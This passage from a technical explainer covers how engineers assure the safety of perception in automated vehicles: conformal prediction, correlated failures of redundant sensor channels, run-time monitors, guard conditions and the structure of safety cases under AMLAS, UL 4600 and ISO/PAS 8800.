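The 10% target is fairly lenient because an image without signals counts as a loss of zero. If half the images were empty, the detector could fail on 20% of the signals in the others and still meet the target. The choice of images probably also made the target easier to meet. The team picked video frames by running a detector with a low threshold, so a signal that this detector overlooked could enter the dataset only if the detector reported something else in the same frame. Even so, the retrained DETR-ResNet50 had a loss of 12% on the test images. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows for an unlucky calibration set. The team doubts that conformal prediction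 alone can reach low enough error rates.

Enlarged boxes give the planner less precise information about the world, and the planner must be able to use it. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, give the example of a kitchen robot that is 60% sure the top shelf is clear and 95% sure about the bottom one. Their method passes the planner a set of likely states instead of a single guess, so the robot can choose the bottom shelf. Unlike conformal prediction, the method relies on the model's probabilities being well calibrated.

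### An average can hide a whole group

Suppose 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector misses all of them but nobody else. The overall miss rate is 1%, so a guarantee of at most 1% still holds. If the 999 calibration examples include nine wheelchair users with the nine highest (worst) scores, the threshold, set at the 990th smallest score, excludes all nine.

If a group makes up a share $g$ of the cases, a guarantee with a target error rate of $\alpha$ only limits the group's error rate to $\alpha/g$. With a 1% target, the detector could miss 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of all pedestrians.

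One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. For a 1% target, each group needs at least 99 examples, so the team would again have to record wheelchair users on purpose. Separate thresholds work well for day and night, because the car can select the right one. They are harder to apply to wheelchair users, because the car would have to recognise the wheelchair before choosing the threshold for detecting the person in it. The safe choice is to use the lowest threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms.

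A change in conditions has a similar effect. If 5% of encounters in use are in fog and the calibration set has no fog, the detector could miss everyone in fog and 1% of everyone else, or about 6% in total. The conformal calculation would not detect the fog, though a run-time check for unfamiliar inputs might.

If developers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can weight the calibration examples to match, much as they would weight test results. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to do this so that the guarantee still holds. If night encounters make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of real use, each night example counts five times and each day example about 0.56 times. With these weights, 1,000 examples are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't help with fog if the calibration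 set has no foggy examples.

A cruder method needs only an upper limit on how much more common any situation is in use than in calibration. If no situation is more than five times as common, a target miss rate of 0.2% guarantees an average miss rate of at most 1%. But the stricter target requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

### Does a larger box prevent a collision?

Enlarging a detector's boxes makes a car safer only if every step in the argument from the larger box to the avoided collision holds. Part of this argument is pure geometry. If the detector's box overlaps the labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5, extending the detector's box by its full width on each side and its full height at the top and bottom always covers the labelled box. At an IoU of 0.7, extending it by 43% of its width and height is enough.

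To conclude that the car will not hit the pedestrian, an engineer also has to assume that the planner keeps clear of the whole enlarged box, and that every pedestrian had a sufficiently accurate box before enlargement. Enlarging the boxes does not support the second assumption. It also widens a 70-centimetre box to 2.1 metres, so a person standing half a metre outside the lane can seem to be in it.

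Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) checked an argument of this kind in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. The argument was that enlarging pedestrian boxes after non-maximum suppression is an effective safety measure. They translated it into formal statements and tried to prove them with a theorem prover, software that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated assumptions. In doing so, they found that the original argument had left out claims it needed.

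This kind of proof is possible because it deals with bounding boxes and their positions, which have exact definitions, rather than with pixels. That the detector finds every pedestrian is an assumption of the proof, which the proof cannot establish, so the engineer still needs test evidence for it.

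## Containing errors with redundancy and run-time checks

Neither tests nor proofs can show that a detector finds every pedestrian, so engineers also try to keep its errors from causing harm. They can add a second perception channel, which has its own sensors and detection software. They can also add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks during operation whether the perception output is reliable enough for the planner to use. Or they can rewrite the conditions for a risky manoeuvre so that a single wrong detection rarely changes the decision.

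A second perception channel could make dangerous failures much rarer and reduce the testing needed, provided the two channels fail independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), a paper from Intel, proposes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car alone. If each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, Weast calculates that both fail together once in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure rule, one channel needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 cars could complete in 300 hours each, whereas testing the whole car directly would take about 300 million hours. Weast assumes this independence without measuring it.

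### When two channels fail together

Suppose each channel misses a given object with probability $p$. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ equal 1 when the first or second channel misses the object, and 0 otherwise. The probability that both miss it is the average of $F_1F_2$, which equals $p^2$ plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, each of which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gives

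$$P(\text{both miss}) = \rho\,p(1-p) + p^2 \approx \rho p + p^2.$$

If each channel misses one object in 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on the correlation.

| Correlation | Objects both channels miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

If the two channels' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second channel misses about 60% of the objects that the first one misses, so adding it removes only about 40% of the misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the channels missed objects independently.

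The effect on testing is just as large. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable case, two independent channels cut the required test data from 1.5 trillion frames to about 52 million. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises the requirement to about 37 billion.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or classified small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or starting weights had almost no effect. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, which is still far too high to estimate the chance that both networks fail together by multiplying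 their failure rates.

The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. When the team sorted the images into eight groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty, the correlation was almost exactly 1 in the most confident group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident. Comparing two such networks would therefore expose few of their confident errors.

The team also tried penalising networks during training for making the same mistake. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the individual networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

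Larger groups of networks also made errors together. Five separately trained networks each recognised about 91% of the letters, but all five were wrong together on about 4% of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about six times in a million. In another experiment, five networks each received a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation dropped to about 0.24, but all five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

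These were toy tasks with tiny images. The networks had only two or three main layers, and some misclassified a third of the photographs. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to those in a real car, but they show that separate training data and different architectures are not enough to justify assuming independence.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring the correlation between the real channels takes about as much data as testing the whole system. To meet a target of one joint miss in a million, two channels that each miss one object in 1,000 need a correlation close to zero, and certainly no higher than about 0.001. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so confirming such a low value takes about 2.7 million trials, compared with the 3 million trials of the complete system that the zero-failure rule requires.

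### Camera and lidar on the same objects

If two networks use the same camera, glare and darkness affect both. Physically different sensors avoid some of these shared causes of error. Weast gives the examples of mud on a camera lens and metal plates in the road that cause radar errors, and neither problem should affect the other sensor.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, tested how far this works for cameras and lidar. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes and recorded which of the two found each object. The table uses their counts, and its last two columns are calculated from those counts and do not appear in the paper.

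| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Adding the second sensor cut the share of objects missed within 10 metres from 19%, with the camera detector alone, to 5%. But the two detectors' misses were not independent at any distance, probably because a distant or half-hidden object gives both sensors little data. If the lowest correlation, 0.16, applied to two channels that each miss one object in 1,000, both would miss the same object about 160 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their misses were independent.

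Inferring from common errors to rare ones is uncertain. These detectors missed many objects, partly because the test included distant and heavily hidden ones. Cao and colleagues also counted a detection only if its box overlapped the labelled box when seen from above, so some of the camera's misses are probably objects that it detected but placed at the wrong distance. They did not study false alarms or include weather and lighting, which can affect both sensors at once.

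They did not include radar either. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) found that rain and overcast skies hardly affected radar detection, an advantage over cameras, but that the radar had considerable difficulty tracking pedestrians and closely grouped objects. A channel that often misses pedestrians does little to protect them, even if its errors are independent of those in other channels.

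### Faults that affect several sensors

Even sensors that work on different physical principles depend on shared calibration values and timestamps. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify faults in cameras, lidar and radar by origin as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact. Calibration and timing faults are especially relevant to redundancy because they can misalign data from different sensors while every sensor still seems to work.

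For example, vibration can rotate a sensor by one degree, which shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. Timing errors can cause larger shifts. Possenti and colleagues released software for injecting faults into recorded sensor data, which can delay camera and lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels between 1.7 and 13 metres in that time.

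Suppose both channels detect the same pedestrian, but a calibration error puts their detections 1.5 metres apart. Software that requires the channels to agree may discard both detections, causing a false negative, while software that accepts either one may report two people, one of them a false positive.

Possenti and colleagues point out that gradual drift is particularly hard to notice because the system keeps operating while its sensors move out of alignment. They also note that combining sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. Suppose two independent channels each miss one object in 1,000, and one of them stops working, unnoticed, for 1% of driving time. That failure alone makes the car miss about ten objects in a million, ten times the rate with both channels working. A redundant system therefore needs a check on each channel as well as on the combined output.

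### Accepting one report or requiring several

The rule for combining channels determines which errors redundancy reduces. Suppose a car has three independent channels that process ten frames a second. Each misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of empty frames.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed per frame | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one channel | 5% | 36 an hour |
| Report if any of the three does | 0.01% | 108 an hour |
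| Report if at least two do | 0.7% | 1 every 9 hours |
| Report only if all three do | 14% | 1 every 28,000 hours |

Accepting a report from any of the three channels reduces misses the most, but it lets through the false alarms of all three. Requiring all three to agree has the opposite effect. A two-out-of-three vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single channel, though the improvement is much smaller if the channels' errors are correlated.

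Combining sensors can also create new false alarms. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, imperfect matching between radar and camera led to false-positive rates of about 4.2% and 4.5%. In one frame, a spurious radar object appeared as a person in the combined output.

Weast treats false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, because a driver behind who keeps a safe distance can stop in time. Weast also notes that human drivers often follow too closely, which weakens that argument.

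### Why a miss is harder to notice

When a detector reports a pedestrian, a run-time monitor can check whether the lidar recorded any echoes inside the bounding box, whether the box's size is plausible for its distance, and whether the object moves at a speed a person could reach. A false positive will often fail at least one of these checks. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no box to check, and the output looks the same as it would for an empty road. A monitor that searched the whole image for missed people would itself be a pedestrian detector and would miss some people too.

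Many monitors rely on uncertainty, raising an alarm when confidence scores are low or several networks disagree. This helps catch a doubtful detection, but not an object that every network misses, such as the stop sign that five detectors missed in tests by Vassilev and colleagues.

Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing either the image or the activity inside the network with what was normal during training. They can detect fog or a dirty lens, but they may not react to a half-hidden pedestrian in an ordinary street. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* adds that monitors of internal activity need access to the network and do not account for how retraining changes it.

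A monitor can also check consistency over time. A person 30 metres away on an open road cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, so the monitor can flag a track that ends when nothing could have hidden the person. It could also flag a label that keeps changing, as it did in the Tempe crash. It cannot flag a person the detector has never found.

Comparing sensors avoids that limitation, but only for objects that at least one sensor detects. In the data from Cao and colleagues, lidar found 42% of the objects that the camera missed, so a comparison could reveal at most that share of the camera's misses. The share was 72% within 10 metres and 24% beyond 50 metres. The monitor would also have to determine whether the camera had missed a real object or the lidar had reported an object that wasn't there.

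Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safe response, such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to a driver. If the alarm is false, each of these responses is a nuisance or a risk. The response can also depend on perception. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre that was meant to be safe.

### A monitor made of readable rules

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* predicts from the driving conditions whether a camera-based detector will miss something. It uses eight values for each image, including weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast. During training, the software groups similar images and learns a rule for each group. A rule might be "if the conditions resemble this typical image, expect the detector to miss an object". The rules are called fuzzy because an image can belong to a group to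 varying degrees.

Engineers can read these rules and look at the typical images, which makes both easier to question than a neural network. The software formed ten groups from 6,127 training images and linked two of them, dark city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days, to unreliable detection. The paper excluded the conditions typical of these two groups from the operational design domain and tested the monitor on about 2,300 images from the rest.

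The paper compared the monitor with several alternatives trained on the same data and with one that raised alarms at random. In this table, the shares of misses caught are derived from the paper's results. A hazardous miss is an undetected car in the area directly ahead.

| Monitor | Frames with any miss that it caught | False alarms, share of all frames | Frames with a hazardous miss that it caught | False alarms, share of all frames |
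|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 24% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 21% | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |

None of these monitors did much better than chance. The neural network caught 85% of the hazardous misses but raised a false alarm in 77% of all frames. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. It raised false alarms in only 1.4% of frames, but that is still about 520 an hour at ten frames a second.

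These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety. The paper attributes the small benefit to the operational design domain, which it says already excluded the unreliable conditions and left little to improve. But about 40% of the remaining frames still contained a missed object. The test is also too small to show whether the monitor improves safety, because only about 11 frames contained a hazardous miss. The figures are also rough, since the share of frames with a miss should be the same for every monitor but ranges from 40% to 47% when calculated.

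On the evidence so far, this monitor is nearly worthless as a last defence against a missed car. The readable rules may be more useful during design, when engineers choose the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive.

### Estimating reliability in each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) also uses driving conditions, but to estimate how often a detector succeeds in each situation. It divides the operational design domain into combinations of conditions, such as "rain, night", and counts successes and failures separately for each. If the car is 80% sure that it is in fog and 20% sure that the air is clear, a miss adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the failure count for clear air.

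With $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a situation, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty are

$$E = \frac{r + 2a}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2},$$

where $a$ is a prior guess at the success rate, usually 0.5. As the counts grow, the guess matters less and the uncertainty falls. The method gave these results for a camera-based detector of people on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images.

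| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The detector performs badly in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure does not show. Developers can also see from the high uncertainty in the last row that they have very little data for that situation. Changing the prior guess from 10% to 90% moves the fog estimate only from 22% to 28%, so even 22 cases are enough to show a serious weakness.

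CUBICS raises no alarms, so it has no missed or false alarms. A developer could turn its estimates into a rule, such as not driving in fog at dawn or dusk. In this dataset, that rule would have avoided 17 of the 8,549 misses, or 0.2%. Most misses occurred in far more common conditions, which is a problem for any monitor that considers only the conditions, including the fuzzy monitor.

The estimates also depend on recognising the situation correctly. Suppose the software wrongly assigns 1% of the clear daytime cases to fog at dawn or dusk. By the formulas above, the estimated recall in fog rises from 25% to about 51%, while the uncertainty falls from 8% to 3%. Herd and colleagues tested such errors and found that they made the estimates too optimistic, especially in situations with little data. They argue that the errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false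 confidence, but this seems doubtful for a situation as rare as fog at dawn.

Another difficulty with using CUBICS on the road is that a car in service has no human labels. Herd and colleagues used such labels to identify the people the detector missed, so the car needs some other source for this information.

### Decisions that err less often than perception

Engineers can also make the decision itself less sensitive to perception errors. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) does this by rewriting the guard condition, which must be true before a car begins a critical manoeuvre. In the paper's example, a car may swerve around an obstacle only if the obstacle blocks its lane and the oncoming lane is clear. The car checks both conditions on a map of its surroundings divided into small cells. Perception software labels the contents of each cell, sometimes wrongly.

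Suppose the car checks 15 cells ahead for flat obstacles, and every obstacle large enough to matter covers at least six. The obvious condition to check is "at least one cell contains an obstacle". In the real world, "at least six cells contain an obstacle" is equivalent, because no relevant obstacle covers fewer. The two conditions can differ only when perception makes errors. Fränzle and Hein assume that the software recognises 85% of occupied cells and wrongly marks 20% of empty ones as occupied.

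| Marked cells required | Reports an obstacle when there is none | Misses an obstacle that covers six cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

If the main danger is swerving for no reason, engineers should require six marked cells. This condition falsely detects an obstacle in 6.1% of cases without one, while the software wrongly marks a single empty cell 20% of the time. But the condition also misses about 17% of real obstacles, slightly more than the 15% of occupied cells that the software misses.

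For the oncoming lane, the dangerous error is missing an obstacle. Based on the same numbers, a reasonable rule would be to treat the lane as blocked once four cells are marked. The car would then miss an obstacle of this size in 0.8% of cases, far less often than the software misses a single occupied cell. But it would also wait unnecessarily in about a third of cases where the lane was clear.

To find the best condition automatically, Fränzle and Hein list every possible combination of cell contents. Some combinations, such as a relevant obstacle that covers only one cell, never occur in reality, so an optimisation program is free to choose what the car does when perception reports one of them. It chooses so that the car wrongly begins the manoeuvre no more often than a set limit allows, but begins it as often as possible when it is justified. If no choice meets the limit, rewriting the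 condition cannot solve the problem, and the car needs better perception.

The number of combinations doubles with every cell, so the basic method becomes impractical beyond about 20 cells. Treating similar combinations as one makes the problem smaller. Fränzle and Hein were still building the software when they wrote the paper, so they report calculations but no experiments.

The calculations in the table assume errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) make a similar assumption in an earlier paper with the same main title, where they prove limits on how often a given condition can be wrong. Fränzle and Hein expect neighbouring cells to have related errors in practice and leave this to future work. Suppose that in 5% of cases without an obstacle, the shadow of a bridge makes the software mark six neighbouring cells at once. The condition is then wrong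 in at least 5% of obstacle-free cases, whichever number from one to six the engineers choose.

If a dangerous obstacle covers only four cells, a condition that requires six marked cells will miss it about half the time, and many of the detections will happen only because nearby cells were wrongly marked. Engineers can avoid the independence assumption by running the rewritten condition on recorded drives and counting its errors, but to show that it meets a very low error limit, they would again need millions of independent cases.

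## Writing the safety argument and judging its strength

By this stage, a developer may have hazard tables, error limits, test results, a few proofs and some run-time checks. None of these alone is enough to show that the car is safe. The safety case has to connect them, and a reviewer has to decide whether each connection is justified.

Suppose a team wants to defend this claim about the detector in the crossing example: "In daylight on UK roads, at up to 60 km/h, the detector loses a pedestrian at a crossing for dangerously long in fewer than one encounter in 10,000." The team could support it with four smaller claims.

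| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: a car that detects everyone at the crossing from 50 metres away, with only short gaps, can stop in time | Braking calculations and simulations with injected errors | The real road and planner behave like the simulated ones |
| Data: the images cover the pedestrians the car will meet | Image counts by weather, distance and clothing, and a check of the labels | The list of conditions omits nothing important |
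| Model: the team trained a suitable network and chose the best version | A log of design decisions and the results of internal tests | Good results on the internal test images carry over to new ones |
| Verification: the finished detector meets the limit | 30,000 encounters from a sealed test set without a dangerous miss | The encounters are independent and match real use |

The safety argument depends on its assumptions as much as on its evidence. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, stopping from 60 km/h takes about 50 metres instead of 25. The detector could pass every test and still leave the car no margin for stopping. False alarms need a separate but similar argument, with evidence from the same detection threshold.

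### AMLAS, a method in six stages

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of York's method for building such a case, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The paper illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector.

1. Scope: engineers work out which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the detector. It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
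2. Requirements: they translate these limits into measures that suit machine learning, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.
3. Data: they specify what the images must contain and how accurate the labels must be, then create separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: developers train many candidate networks, record their decisions and choose one using the internal test set.
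5. Verification: the team tests that network on images that played no part in development.
6. Deployment: they repeat the tests on the vehicle's own computer and plan how to monitor the assumptions in use.

Each AMLAS stage comes with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks for the project's details. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* follows AMLAS, and another team applied it to a wildfire alert system, where the two main hazards were missing a real emergency and reporting a false one.

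The stop-sign limits are only illustrative. At 30 frames a second, false detections in 1% of frames would affect 1,080 frames an hour, so the safety argument would depend heavily on how later software filters them.

The second-stage requirement may not preserve the error limits set in the first stage. For a single class, average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall as the detection threshold changes. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of frames with no false alarms, and misses it in the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets the second-stage requirement but violates the first-stage limit of 95%.

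Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team has to justify the figure of 0.90. For position errors, the team needs to show that any detector that violates the 1.2-metre limit also fails the precision requirement. Paterson and colleagues instead propose checking the converse, that boxes too inaccurate for the precision requirement also violate the 1.2-metre limit. Testing the three original limits directly would avoid the problem.

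They also recommend including more of the difficult but realistic cases in the verification data, such as a partly hidden sign in fog. This is a good way to find faults, but a team that also wants to estimate the miss rate in use must either use a second, representative test set or weight the results.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third and most recent edition of UL 4600, lists the topics that a safety case must address but does not set a test for the vehicle to pass, so the developer has to argue that the error rates it reports are low enough. This edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The 2022 edition had revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking.

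ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the existing car safety standards to AI. It contains no general error limits because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own safety argument. The December 2024 text is still the published edition, but ISO marked it as due for revision on 10 February 2026.

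*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists what PD ISO/PAS 8800 requires at each phase. Developers must trace every requirement on the AI system to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. They must analyse how gaps in the data could violate those requirements, and set a pass mark for every test. If the detector meets its requirements only in some conditions, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers could then lower the vehicle's speed or exclude the conditions in which the detector doesn't meet its requirements.

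### How far to trust a test result

A correct test result can still be weak evidence. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, therefore separate the argument that a detector performs well from the argument that the evidence for this deserves trust. They mark six places in a safety case that need the second kind of argument:

- the assumptions about operating conditions
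- the performance limits
- the training process
- the training data
- the test data
- the test results.

A reviewer should ask whether the test images could expose the faults that matter and whether they represent real use. The reviewer should also ask whether a better score means fewer dangerous errors, and whether the score provides any evidence about undiscovered causes of error.

Burton and colleagues examined a pedestrian detector for feature maps (parts of the network that react to particular visual patterns) that responded to people's legs. They then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images. Ten of these feature maps were active for 80 to 85% of the unmasked pedestrians but only 5 to 25% of the masked ones. Counting misses alone would not have revealed that the network relied on legs.

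The experiment is less conclusive about the detector's errors. The team had selected feature maps that responded to the lower body, so those maps could be expected to stop responding when the lower body was covered. In the example image, the detector still found a woman whose lower half was covered. The experiment does give reason to suspect that the detector may miss people whose lower bodies are hidden, which could be investigated by counting misses among people behind parked cars.

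### From causes to errors

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a failure back through several steps. For example, a training set with few wheelchair users (the cause) can produce a network that recognises them poorly (the insufficiency). If the network then misses a wheelchair user (the error) and no later check compensates, the whole system fails.

Burton groups the evidence to match these steps. Engineers can measure the system's failure rate directly, study weaknesses in the network, show how many errors the run-time checks catch, and show that changes to the design or training data removed some causes of error. He expects that a safety argument will usually need more than one kind of evidence. His analysis of a pedestrian detector includes these examples.

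| Error | Possible cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Overconfident scores | Adjust the scores to match actual error rates | None listed |
| Miss | Sensitivity to small image changes | Train on deliberately altered images | Certificate of robustness |
| Miss | Incomplete specification | Balance the training data | Compare with other sensors |
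| False alarm | Misleading patterns in the training data | Improve the training data | Plausibility checks |
| False alarm | Distribution shift | None listed | Detect unfamiliar inputs |

Burton warns that there may be no effective measure against misses during operation, whereas filters can often remove false alarms. The table lists two measures against misses, a robustness certificate and a second sensor, but the certificate can hold for a wrong answer, and the second sensor may miss the same person as the first.

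This difference affects how low the detector's own error rates must be. Suppose the whole system may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. If a comparison with lidar catches 42% of the camera detector's misses, the most it could catch in the data from Cao and colleagues, the detector may miss no more than one pedestrian in 5,800. If plausibility checks catch 99% of false alarms, the detector may raise 100 times as many as the system limit allows. The argument that misses are rare enough therefore has to rely mainly on the detector's training and testing, and the team can choose a threshold that accepts more false alarms in order to reduce misses.

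### Writing down the doubts

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two types in a set of safety-case templates for a UK defence laboratory. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector loses a pedestrian with an umbrella. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the labellers may have overlooked the same people as the detector, the test result is weak evidence for the claim, though the detector may still be good enough.

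The team can answer a defeater with new evidence or by narrowing the claim, for example by excluding rain. If it can do neither, the doubt should stay in the safety case, where a reviewer can see it. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim.

Small doubts about individual claims add up. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four smaller claims about the crossing detector, and the doubts are independent, confidence that all four are true is only 66%. It would drop to 60%, the lowest possible value, if no two of the claims could be false together. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic and expect most teams to judge the remaining doubt without numbers.

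Some doubts about perception are especially hard to remove. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that engineers assure conventional critical systems by combining tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, but that nobody has such an understanding of a large neural network.

The usual alternative is a simpler guard that engineers can verify. A guard can keep a drone inside its permitted airspace by checking its position with conventional navigation equipment. But a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians needs the pedestrians' positions. It must either take them from the car's world model, along with any errors, or detect pedestrians with its own neural network, which engineers would have to assure too.

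Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on learned perception. A conventionally engineered emergency brake would support the main safety claim, and the neural networks would only have to make its interventions rare. This requires much less confidence in the networks, but the brake must recognise every relevant danger without machine learning. They acknowledge that such brakes cover only some hazards. In tests they cite, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

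### What a team can claim

The evidence can support a claim that the error rate is below a stated limit, on stated data and in stated conditions. For example, a developer could claim, "In 30,000 encounters drawn at random from our daytime recordings on UK roads, version 4 of the detector had no dangerous misses, so its rate of dangerous misses in such encounters is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence." A reviewer can check every part of this claim, including the sampling and the labels.

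A claim about future driving also needs assumptions about use: "In service, the detector will have a dangerous miss in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, provided that the streets, weather and pedestrians match our recordings." The test results cannot establish the condition after "provided that", so the team needs separate evidence for it, such as traffic surveys, and someone responsible for checking it after release. A crash bound from a method like ISCaP is also this kind of claim if it assumes that misses are independent.

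No amount of testing supports the claim that a detector has no unknown error modes. The team can instead report what its search for them found. This is less reassuring, but a reviewer can check a statement such as "We traced 500 misses to 40 causes, and we estimate a 3% chance that the next miss from the same conditions has a new cause."

### Common flaws

A reviewer can look for these flaws in a safety case:

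- A limit has two meanings. Where no stop sign exists, Hawkins requires that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that false detections may occur in less than 1% of frames, but the sentence could also permit them in 98%.
- The dataset cannot meet its own requirements. The same example calls for every workable combination of six conditions, for all kinds of sign. There are up to 1,728 combinations, but 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign provide only about 1,200 images per kind. Artificial images can fill the gap, but then the team has to show that they are realistic.
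- An average replaces a limit for each object. If "95% of frames" means an average over all stop signs, the detector could miss one sign in 20 in every frame.
- The team tested different software. It verified the full network, but the car runs a compressed version with less precise weights.
- The same evidence appears twice. A low miss rate supports the claim that the network is good, and also the claim that the training data were adequate. If the test images have the same gaps as the training images, both claims lose their support.
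- The case covers only one type of error. It reports a recall of 99.9% but not that the team lowered the threshold until the car braked for shadows.
- Two teams rely on each other. The detector team accepts gaps of five frames because the tracker will fill them, while the tracker team assumes that gaps never exceed one frame.
- The team dismisses a doubt without evidence. It marks "labellers may overlook people" as resolved because the labellers attended a training course.

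### Driving models without an object list

These arguments assume that the perception component reports a list of objects. A vision-language-action model does not have to produce a separate object list. It takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and written explanations.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose a method called RAISE for arguing that such systems are safe. They apply it to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using only a camera. Their hazard analysis covers nine situations, such as changing lanes, reversing and being at an intersection. For each situation, they consider what a dangerous instruction could cause. They also consider what should happen after a safe instruction, which a conventional hazard analysis does not.

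Yu and colleagues provide two argument patterns, one for the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. An algorithm breaks each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them. The patterns deal with instructions, and the researchers leave inconsistencies in perception to future work.

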